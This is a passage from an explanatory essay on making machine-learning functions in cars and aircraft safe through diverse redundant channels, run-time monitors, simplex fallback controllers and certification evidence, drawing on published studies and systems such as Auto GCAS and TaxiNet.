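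Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made errors that were more alike. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee diversity.

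Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes does not identify which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

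The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters.

These results transfer only partly to control. None of these models was steering a vehicle, and Kim and colleagues measured what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often that occurs. A multiple-choice question also has few wrong answers, whereas a steering angle can be wrong by any amount, so two faulty steering commands may differ enough for a comparison to catch them. But if both models mistake the same repaired crack in the road for a lane marking, their steering angles will probably be close. The language-model results are a good reason to measure independence in control systems, but they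 are not an estimate of it.

### Several detectors in one car

N-version machine learning applies N-version programming to learned models. Researchers have tried it on several driving tasks. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) deals with road signs and cites a 2018 study of steering control.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detection networks on the same camera images from the driving simulator CARLA and compared all 21 possible pairs. YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n, both from the YOLO family, were both wrong on about 16 per cent of the objects that counted in the test, including false detections. The most complementary pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, were both wrong on about 7 per cent. If the networks had made errors independently at the same overall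 rates, both networks in either pair would have been wrong on about 4 per cent at most.

Architecture mattered much more here than in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the earlier experiment varied the architecture only by adding a layer, while FCOS and SSD are separate designs. The tasks and networks in the two experiments differ too much to be sure.

Nagao and Machida also measured how voting affected detection. Their score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The best of the first five networks scored 0.588 alone. Combining four networks and requiring at least two to report an object raised the score to 0.609. Adding the fifth and weakest network and requiring three to agree lowered it to 0.559. Requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410.

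The right voting rule depends on whether missing pedestrians or braking needlessly is worse, as with M-out-of-N voting in hardware. But the detectors' individual error rates are far higher than those in hardware, and combining four detectors gave a score only slightly better than that of the best one.

### When one network fuses all the sensors

Whether a car's cameras and lidar act as two independent channels for detecting obstacles depends on how the software combines their data. In one arrangement, a separate network for each sensor produces a list of objects, and another program merges the lists. In the other, a single fusion network produces one list from all the sensors' data.

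BEVFusion, a widely used fusion network, converts camera images and lidar points into two grids of numbers that describe the scene from above, joins the grids and passes them through further layers that find the objects. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed one sensor at a time and measured the mAP of BEVFusion and two networks designed to cope better with a missing sensor. They used nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore.

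| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

When BEVFusion lost its lidar, it detected almost nothing, although all the cameras still worked. The images contained enough information for far better detection, since StreamPETR, a camera-only network, scores 0.550 on the same dataset. Similarly, in earlier tests reported in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), the fusion methods detected no objects when every lidar point was missing.

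*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) explains that if the lidar fails and its grid fills with zeros, the combined grid looks unlike anything in the training data. The later layers have learned to interpret both halves together, so the failed half also disrupts their use of the working one. Because the function needs both sensors, or in BEVFusion's case at least the lidar, a second sensor can add a way to fail instead of protecting against failure.

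Corrupted data from a sensor can harm detection more than losing that sensor entirely. On nuScenes' broader detection score, BEVFusion reached 0.536 with the lidar alone but only 0.345 in the heaviest version of a test that Essl and colleagues label "camera fog". If the fog affected only the cameras, as the label suggests, the network would have done better with the cameras switched off. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in another task, where fusing data from a corrupted sensor gave worse results than using one sound sensor alone.

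Engineers can train fusion networks to tolerate a missing sensor. Essl and colleagues trained a network on a mix of examples with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras, and let it skip the fusion step when one sensor was absent. The network kept most of its performance with lidar alone, but with cameras alone it still scored far below StreamPETR. The system must also detect that a sensor is missing. A dirty lens is harder to handle, because the camera still delivers data in a valid format but with the wrong content.

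Other designs learn how much weight to give each sensor. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) turns the grids into objects with three decoders, one for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. Choosing the most confident decoder performed badly because the three had learned separately and their confidence scores were not comparable. A learned selector worked better, but all three decoders then depend on that single component, as redundant hardware depends on a voter, and the selector is much harder to verify completely than a voter.

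Even a fusion network that still works after losing any sensor produces only one output. Nothing outside the network can check whether the camera and the lidar agreed, because it has already merged their data. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to test such a network as a single system, rather than test its sensors separately and combine the results as they would for redundant channels.

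Fusion has an advantage when everything works. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) found that four fusion networks scored between 0.673 and 0.721 on nuScenes, while combining separate camera and lidar results afterwards scored 0.667. A fusion network can use a faint shape in the image and a few lidar points that would each be too weak alone. Designers who keep the channels separate can compare them, but may lose some everyday accuracy. They could also run a fusion network alongside the separate ones, which would take more computing.

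### How much independence separate sensors recover

The best answer to shared errors is design diversity, with different sensors and a separate model for each. A model that receives distances has difficulty with different cases from one that receives colours. Gottschalk and colleagues found some support for this with five networks that each received a different view of a three-dimensional digit. The average correlation was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that received the same image, but the views were a very simplified substitute for real sensors.

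Cao and colleagues made a more realistic measurement. They ran StreamPETR on the camera images and a separate network, TransFusion-L, on the lidar data, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detected. The last column below is the product of the two individual miss rates.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
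| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 metres, the camera network missed a third of the objects that the lidar network missed, close to the 30 per cent in the example above. Adding the camera to the lidar therefore cut the share of missed objects to a third, whereas independent errors would have cut it to less than a fifth. The correlation between the two networks' errors is about 0.16 at that distance. Over all distances it is higher, at about 0.40, partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors.

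The two sensors had different weaknesses, as one would expect from the argument for diversity. The camera detected and the lidar missed 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, which reflect few laser pulses because they are small, but this happened with only 2.9 per cent of trucks. With trucks, the lidar was more often the only sensor to succeed.

These miss rates can't be read as rates of dangerous failures, because the test evaluates single moments, includes partly hidden objects, and counts a detection as a miss if its position is too inaccurate. The test also leaves out false detections, so it can't be used to estimate how often a car that responded to either sensor would brake unnecessarily. Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or lighting, where the difference between sensors should matter most.

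Separate channels can still share equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, can corrupt the data before the channels are combined. If one faulty clock timestamps both sensors' data incorrectly, using different sensors and models offers little protection.

The program that merges the results can fail too. Baidu's Apollo driving system processes camera and lidar data with different models and then combines the outputs. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues simulated faults such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position. They ran the same scenarios with and without each fault to isolate its effect. Some faults caused Apollo to violate safety requirements, and the researchers reproduced more than 60 per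 cent of these violations on a real vehicle. The results show that separate models are not sufficient protection, but they do not measure how often such failures occur in normal use, because the method deliberately searches for them.

A designer can also build one channel without machine learning. For example, a program could group nearby lidar points and request braking for any solid object in the car's path. The program shares no training data with the learned channel. The survey *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) lists rule-based and probabilistic methods among the alternatives that can provide this diversity. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also recommends sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, and diverse training sets and development tools.

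A rule-based channel should avoid errors that come from training, but it can still share other errors with a learned channel. If a dark, wet surface returns too few laser pulses, a program and a network that use the same lidar will both miss it. Gottschalk, Nagao, Cao and their colleagues compared learned models only with each other, so their figures don't show how much independence a rule-based channel would add.

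Proving that learned models fail independently is even harder than making them more independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images engineers would need to show that a car's perception is sufficiently safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, testing the whole system directly would take 1.5 trillion images. If the system had two independent channels, testing each one separately would take 52 million in total. But a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise that number to 37 billion, and showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore would take about as many images as the direct test.

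## Monitors and fallback controllers for learned functions

If engineers can't show that a learned function is reliable enough, they can add a monitor that switches it off when it becomes dangerous and a simpler controller that takes over. This disable-on-fault design has to work even when no part is broken. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. In one case, the network misidentified a runway marking as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. Checks on the camera and the computer would have detected no fault, so a monitor has to examine the network's output or its input.

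Testing before deployment can't remove the need for monitors and fallback controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design-time evidence always leaves a gap, because a system in an open environment will meet situations its designers did not anticipate. It proposes a run-time monitor and a verified fallback to close that gap.

### The simplex architecture

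The usual arrangement is the simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. Run-time assurance is the broader term for designs that correct unsafe commands while a system operates. A simplex system repeats these steps many times a second:

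1. The complex controller, here the learned function, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch sends the fallback controller's command to the actuators instead.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change that controller. A company could retrain its network every month and keep the same verified monitor, switch and fallback.

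Even with a monitor and fallback, the network still has to be fairly reliable. Suppose it proposes a dangerous command once an hour, and the monitor or fallback fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. A dangerous command then takes effect about once in 10,000 hours. If the network proposed one only once in 1,000 hours, a dangerous command would take effect about once in 10 million hours. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see run-time assurance as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

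ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, sets out the architecture as a design pattern in which monitors and one or more recovery functions surround a "complex function". The standard's first version, from 2017, follows the simplex architecture, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, the second also allows other ways of correcting commands. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, treats a learned component as a complex function. He says the goal is to let developers improve the component without recertifying the whole aircraft, which depends on regulators accepting the monitors. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

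Recovery functions can conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

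### Switching early enough

A simplex system works only if it switches while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which the fallback can keep the system acceptable from then on, which excludes some states that are acceptable at the moment. A car heading at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away is outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because it can't stop in time.

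For a car whose fallback is to brake in a straight line, the distance it needs to a stationary obstacle is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the braking deceleration. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the brakes need another 0.4 seconds to build up, so the delay can be 0.5 seconds. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away.

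The 50-metre figure assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in that half-second, the car needs about 57 metres to stop. If instead the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, it needs 90. In either case, a monitor that relies on the 50-metre figure would switch as designed, but too late to keep the car from hitting the obstacle.

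If the model of the car is correct, the car stays safe whatever command the network outputs. The car starts in the safe set, the switch accepts a command only if it keeps the car in that set, and the fallback never takes the car out of it.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. For these, it is easier to have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre before accepting each command, and check that it avoids every hazard and ends in a known safe condition, such as standstill. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres can be more sensitive to noise.

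With such a simulation, even the fallback can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's plans during operation, so they don't have to be proven safe in advance. If the fallback fails to produce a safe new plan, the system follows the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the system provably prevented collisions although the neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the model used in the checks, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that turns more slowly than the model predicts.

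### Checking the output or the input

According to Cofer, a monitor can check a learned component's inputs, internal values and outputs, as well as the state of the whole system. Checks on the outputs and the system state can use physical limits. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves half a metre in a tenth of a second. If a network estimates the aircraft's position ten times a second, a jump of 3 metres between estimates must be an error. A slow drift would pass this check, as would valid but wrong sensor data, so the monitor needs another source for the position, such as satellite navigation.

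Input monitors check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images or measurements unlike the training data. They need no second measurement of the aircraft's position, and they can react to fog before an obstacle appears. However, unfamiliar inputs do not reliably indicate wrong outputs, because a network may recognise a runway in unusual light and miss another in an ordinary image.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the system was designed for. The second compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded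 during correct detections.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway. The rates below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
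| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors rejected wrong results at only a slightly higher rate than correct ones. The third was more selective but still missed four errors in five. With all three in use, the network was wrong on about 18 per cent of the remaining images, only slightly less than without the monitors.

The first monitor's poor performance is partly excusable because its purpose is to keep the system within its intended conditions, whether or not the network is right outside them. The other two were also deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that such monitors leave the function available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

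They then degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor rejected 96 per cent of the network's errors, but also 94 per cent of its correct results. With the strongest random noise, it rejected every image, which is reasonable if such noise is rare and the aircraft can manage without the function. With a medium level of frosted blur, however, the monitor rejected only 16 per cent of the errors and 22 per cent of the correct results, so rejecting results at random would have worked better.

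Monitors based on physical limits can ignore harmless errors. If the network misplaces the runway slightly but the aircraft stays well within its safe set, switching is unnecessary. These monitors intervene needlessly mainly when their safety margins are too wide. In the braking example, a monitor that always assumed a wet road would intervene at 90 metres instead of 50.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also be useful even when it is too unreliable to trigger the switch to a fallback controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using it to recognise gradual changes in the data, which can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise its safety case.

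### False alarms at ten decisions a second

A learned function that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If its monitor raises a false alarm on one decision in 10,000, the monitor will switch off a healthy function 3.6 times an hour. Reducing this to once in 10,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a billion decisions.

A persistence filter reduces needless switch-offs by waiting for several alarms in a row. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm often causes the next. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce needless switch-offs to about one in 28 million hours. The third column of the table assumes instead that each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next decision, while the overall share of false alarms stays at one in 10,000. The last column gives the extra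 distance a car travels at 72 km/h while the filter waits.

| Alarms required in a row | Needless switch-offs per hour, independent | Needless switch-offs per hour, 50% continue | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 0.9 | 2 m |
| 3 | 0.00000004 | 0.45 | 4 m |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.11 | 8 m |

With this correlation, even a system that requires five alarms in a row would switch off needlessly about once every nine hours. The designer must also add the extra distance to the 50 metres the car needed in the earlier example.

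The delay grows further if the monitor misses some of the wrong outputs, because each miss restarts the count. If the alarms were independent, the three runway monitors combined would raise three alarms in a row after about 1.5 seconds on average for a network that kept giving wrong results, and after about 2.6 seconds for one that kept giving correct results. A filter can suppress isolated false alarms, but it can't compensate for a monitor that barely distinguishes correct results from wrong ones.

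### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced in 2014, is probably the best-known run-time assurance system in service. It contains no machine learning, and the complex controller is the human pilot. It therefore shows how well a monitor and a simple fallback can work, but not how well they would handle a neural network's errors.

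Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

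Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two were written at different times. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths in crashes where a working aircraft flies into the ground. That figure does not measure how often the system would intervene needlessly.

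The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention. In a 1995 study, researchers tested when pilots would consider an intervention too early by having them fly towards the ground and begin the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.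 At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

This small margin suits a manoeuvre that engineers understand well. The case for waiting so long is weaker in a driverless car, because the people around it may move in ways its monitor can't predict.

A newer system, Guardrails, mixes the primary and backup controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly between them. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe how a number *λ* sets the backup's share, rising from 0 (full pilot control) towards 1 (full backup control) as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe set. They tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and the permitted area. It kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The system supervised a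 human in these tests too, although its designers also intend it for AI controllers.

### Neural networks that avoid other aircraft

Airborne collision avoidance is a more direct test, because engineers have built neural networks for it. A common example is ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) includes it in an overview of aviation applications and explains that in some of them, engineers use a network only to save memory or computing time and already have an alternative. If such a network also has a few well-defined numerical inputs instead of images, they may be able to prove that it has no unintended behaviour.

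Cofer describes the verification of a different network, which Boeing developed. He and his colleagues analysed it with Marabou, a program that checks whether a neural network can ever violate a stated property. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying dangerously close (within 2,750 metres) in the same direction. But they found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

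The analysis found that error in advance, but it covers only the properties that the engineers thought to check. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, therefore added run-time assurance. When another aircraft comes too close, the neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance plan. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan, assesses the separation, and selects one. The demonstrations included different encounter geometries, a moving area of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. Cofer reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so the results show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

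The simplex architecture suits this task well because a conventional planner already exists and the monitor can check separation using reported positions, without interpreting images. Its check still relies on assumptions about how the other aircraft will fly.

### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing's TaxiNet is a harder case because its input is a camera image. The network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards it. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

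*SAVER* (2024) describes a test of TaxiNet with noisy images in which the aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline. After 100 metres, the probability that it had come within 1 metre of the line was below 90 per cent. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the sequence of TaxiNet's estimates and the aircraft's movements to calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The sequence matters because the controller can correct a single bad estimate, but several errors in the same direction can steer the aircraft off the edge.

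It is hard to predict which visual details will cause such errors. The 2020 researchers removed a simulated tyre mark from their tests because it had almost no effect on the network, yet a runway marking caused errors in the network in the 2022 study.

Cofer (2020) describes a run-time assurance system for this task that estimates the aircraft's position in three ways. One integrates GPS speed, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third uses accelerations from the inertial system. The system selects the estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would stop. It then lets the aircraft continue normally, slows it or stops it.

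Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and makes the fallback more effective. Suppose the aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centreline and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From 5 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves about 1.1 metres sideways. To stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, it must begin braking when it is 0.4 metres from it. At half the speed, it moves less than 0.3 metres sideways while stopping, so it can wait until it is 1.2 metres from the centreline. Slowing down first therefore avoids many needless stops on the runway.

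To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, or trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer also reports that his team used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects monitors and issues commands, along with a proof that this logic is correct. The proof does not cover whether GPS gives the right position.

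Other groups have run related tests on real aircraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, as part of a project with EASA. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones whose run-time assurance operated independently of the unassured autopilot.

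### When the monitor uses the same sensors

A monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail for the same reason, just as redundant channels can fail together through a shared part. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 per cent of such errors, a dangerous error goes undetected once in 100,000 hours. But if the conditions behind a tenth of the errors, such as glare, also make the monitor miss them, this happens about once in 9,000 hours, and most of the undetected errors come from those shared conditions.

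A monitor can be given other sensors, as in the taxiing system, which uses GPS and inertial measurements, but that system's three position estimates are not fully independent. The system uses the image-based estimate to correct the GPS position, and it starts the inertial estimate from whichever of the other two is best. A wrong position can therefore spread to all three estimates.

Auto GCAS shares navigation data with the rest of the aircraft and relies on checks of that data. Without these checks, a faulty inertial system could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe tests for missing signals and unreasonable values, and the system does not intervene if it detects either. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without protection. Wrong data that passed the checks could still make the system respond wrongly.

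### When there is no simple fallback

An aircraft in flight can often climb or circle, and one that is taxiing can stop. A car can also stop, but stopping in traffic may be dangerous. Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can really define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

When a monitor intervenes depends partly on the assumptions built into it about other vehicles. Take the car from the earlier example, following another at 72 km/h with a gap of 40 metres, or two seconds. If the monitor allowed for the car ahead stopping instantly, it would require a gap of 50 metres and would brake constantly in ordinary traffic. If it instead allows for the car ahead starting at the same speed and braking at no more than 8 metres per second squared, that car travels at least 25 metres before stopping, so a gap of 25 metres is enough. This assumption makes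 the fallback usable, but it is wrong if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops more abruptly than braking would allow.

The Black-Box Simplex method helps only partly. A car can follow its last checked plan when it finds no better one, but the check becomes outdated as other vehicles move. The car needs at least some working perception to detect this.

Engineers have therefore begun to apply the simplex idea to perception as well as control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a safety component that uses a different method, and lets the two work together. A simple obstacle detector that reliably finds solid objects ahead can prevent many collisions by braking, without reading road signs or planning a route. But it can't determine whether the vehicle should stop in a tunnel or continue to the exit.

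The fallback also needs a working computer. In *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023) propose that a car shut down less important programs after a computer fails and use the freed capacity to restart critical ones. In one simulated scenario, this reduced the extra resources needed for redundancy by 80 per cent compared with running the backups all the time. The less important programs became less reliable as a result.

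The objection is therefore strongest when applied to the whole task of driving. Run-time assurance can protect well against specific dangers, such as hitting an object ahead, for which braking is usually a suitable response. It protects much less well when the right response depends on the same understanding of the scene that the learned function got wrong, as in the Cruise collision.

### What frequent interventions do to people

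If a car raises 3.6 false alarms an hour and hands control to its driver each time, the driver may soon stop taking them seriously. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. They would then lose its protection in a real emergency.

One remedy is to intervene as late as safety allows, as Auto GCAS does. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller margins but gives less protection. Gradual interventions, such as the blended commands of Guardrails or the slow-down step in the taxiing system, are less disruptive than a complete switch.

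A system can also return control to the learned function automatically. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. They add a way to switch back, and they retrain the neural controller to make it safer. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using different thresholds for leaving and resuming normal operation, to keep such a system from switching back and forth.

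These remedies help more with annoyance and trust than with keeping the operator ready to take over. When a system blends in its corrections smoothly, the operator may not notice that it is correcting more and more errors, and may be unprepared when it reaches its limit. Auto GCAS therefore tells the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and records data on each one. For a learned function, engineers could also use such records to see how often it depends on its fallback.

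## What standards and regulators ask of learned functions

Engineers who pair a learned function with a monitor and a fallback still have to convince a regulator that the combination is safe. For conventional software, most of the evidence concerns how they developed it, and much of that evidence doesn't exist for a trained function. EASA was still consulting on a replacement for that evidence in 2026, and the FAA's 2024 plan gave no date for its own formal guidance.

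### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Aviation regulators expect software to be developed with a thoroughness that matches the harm an error could do, but they don't expect engineers to calculate how often a program will fail. The five design assurance levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, for software with no effect on safety.

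At the higher levels, engineers derive detailed requirements from those of the aircraft and write code to meet them. They then show that every piece of code serves a requirement, because code without one may do something nobody intended. For a rule like the 27-foot condition in the Boeing 737's autothrottle, an engineer can point to both the instruction and the requirement behind it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that designers can't derive detailed requirements for a learned function and check them against the higher-level requirements. A neural network may have thousands of weights that only do basic arithmetic, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "steer left if the centreline is to the left".

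Test coverage is also not a meaningful measure for neural networks. Testers of conventional software check that their tests have run every instruction and, at higher assurance levels, every branch. An instruction that no test reaches indicates either a missing test or unnecessary code. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore give 100 per cent coverage without showing whether the network will process the next image correctly.

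Existing methods can still show that the aircraft's computer and software run the trained network correctly, but not that the network's outputs are right. Checking execution matters because engineers train the network on powerful machines and then transfer it to small avionics computers.

EASA wants to fill this gap with "learning assurance", in which evidence about data partly replaces evidence about code. Developers must define the conditions in which the function will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and record how they produced each version of the model. They must also quantify how well the model's performance will carry over to new inputs.

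It is hard to show by testing that a network's error rate is reassuringly low. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At ten images a second, that would be about 11 wrong outputs an hour. The calculation holds only if the test images are a fair sample of those the camera will capture in service.

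### What testing can show

Engineers could instead test the complete system until its record speaks for itself. If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λT*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *λ*, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

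*T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

| Severity class | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with ten aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | about two weeks |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about 3 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | about 340 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | about 34,000 years |

If the system fails once during the longest test, the engineers must either extend the test to about 4.7 billion hours in total or correct the fault and start again. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish such low failure rates for conventional software either. Regulators accept conventional software anyway because disciplined development gives them a separate reason to expect few errors. That reason is weaker for a learned function, so the case for accepting one depends more on tests that are too short to establish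 the failure rate.

Developers can accumulate hours much faster in simulators than in aircraft, and can concentrate on difficult moments. However, a simulator reproduces only the situations and image details that its designers included, which may not include an unexpected runway marking.

Retraining adds to the work because hours flown with the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. The FAA wants each new version to go through safety assurance. It also distinguishes learned functions, which stay fixed in service, from learning functions, which keep changing. Engineers have no fixed model to test if a function learns in flight, and in 2024 the FAA expected research on how to assure learning functions to take more than three years.

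### EASA's limits

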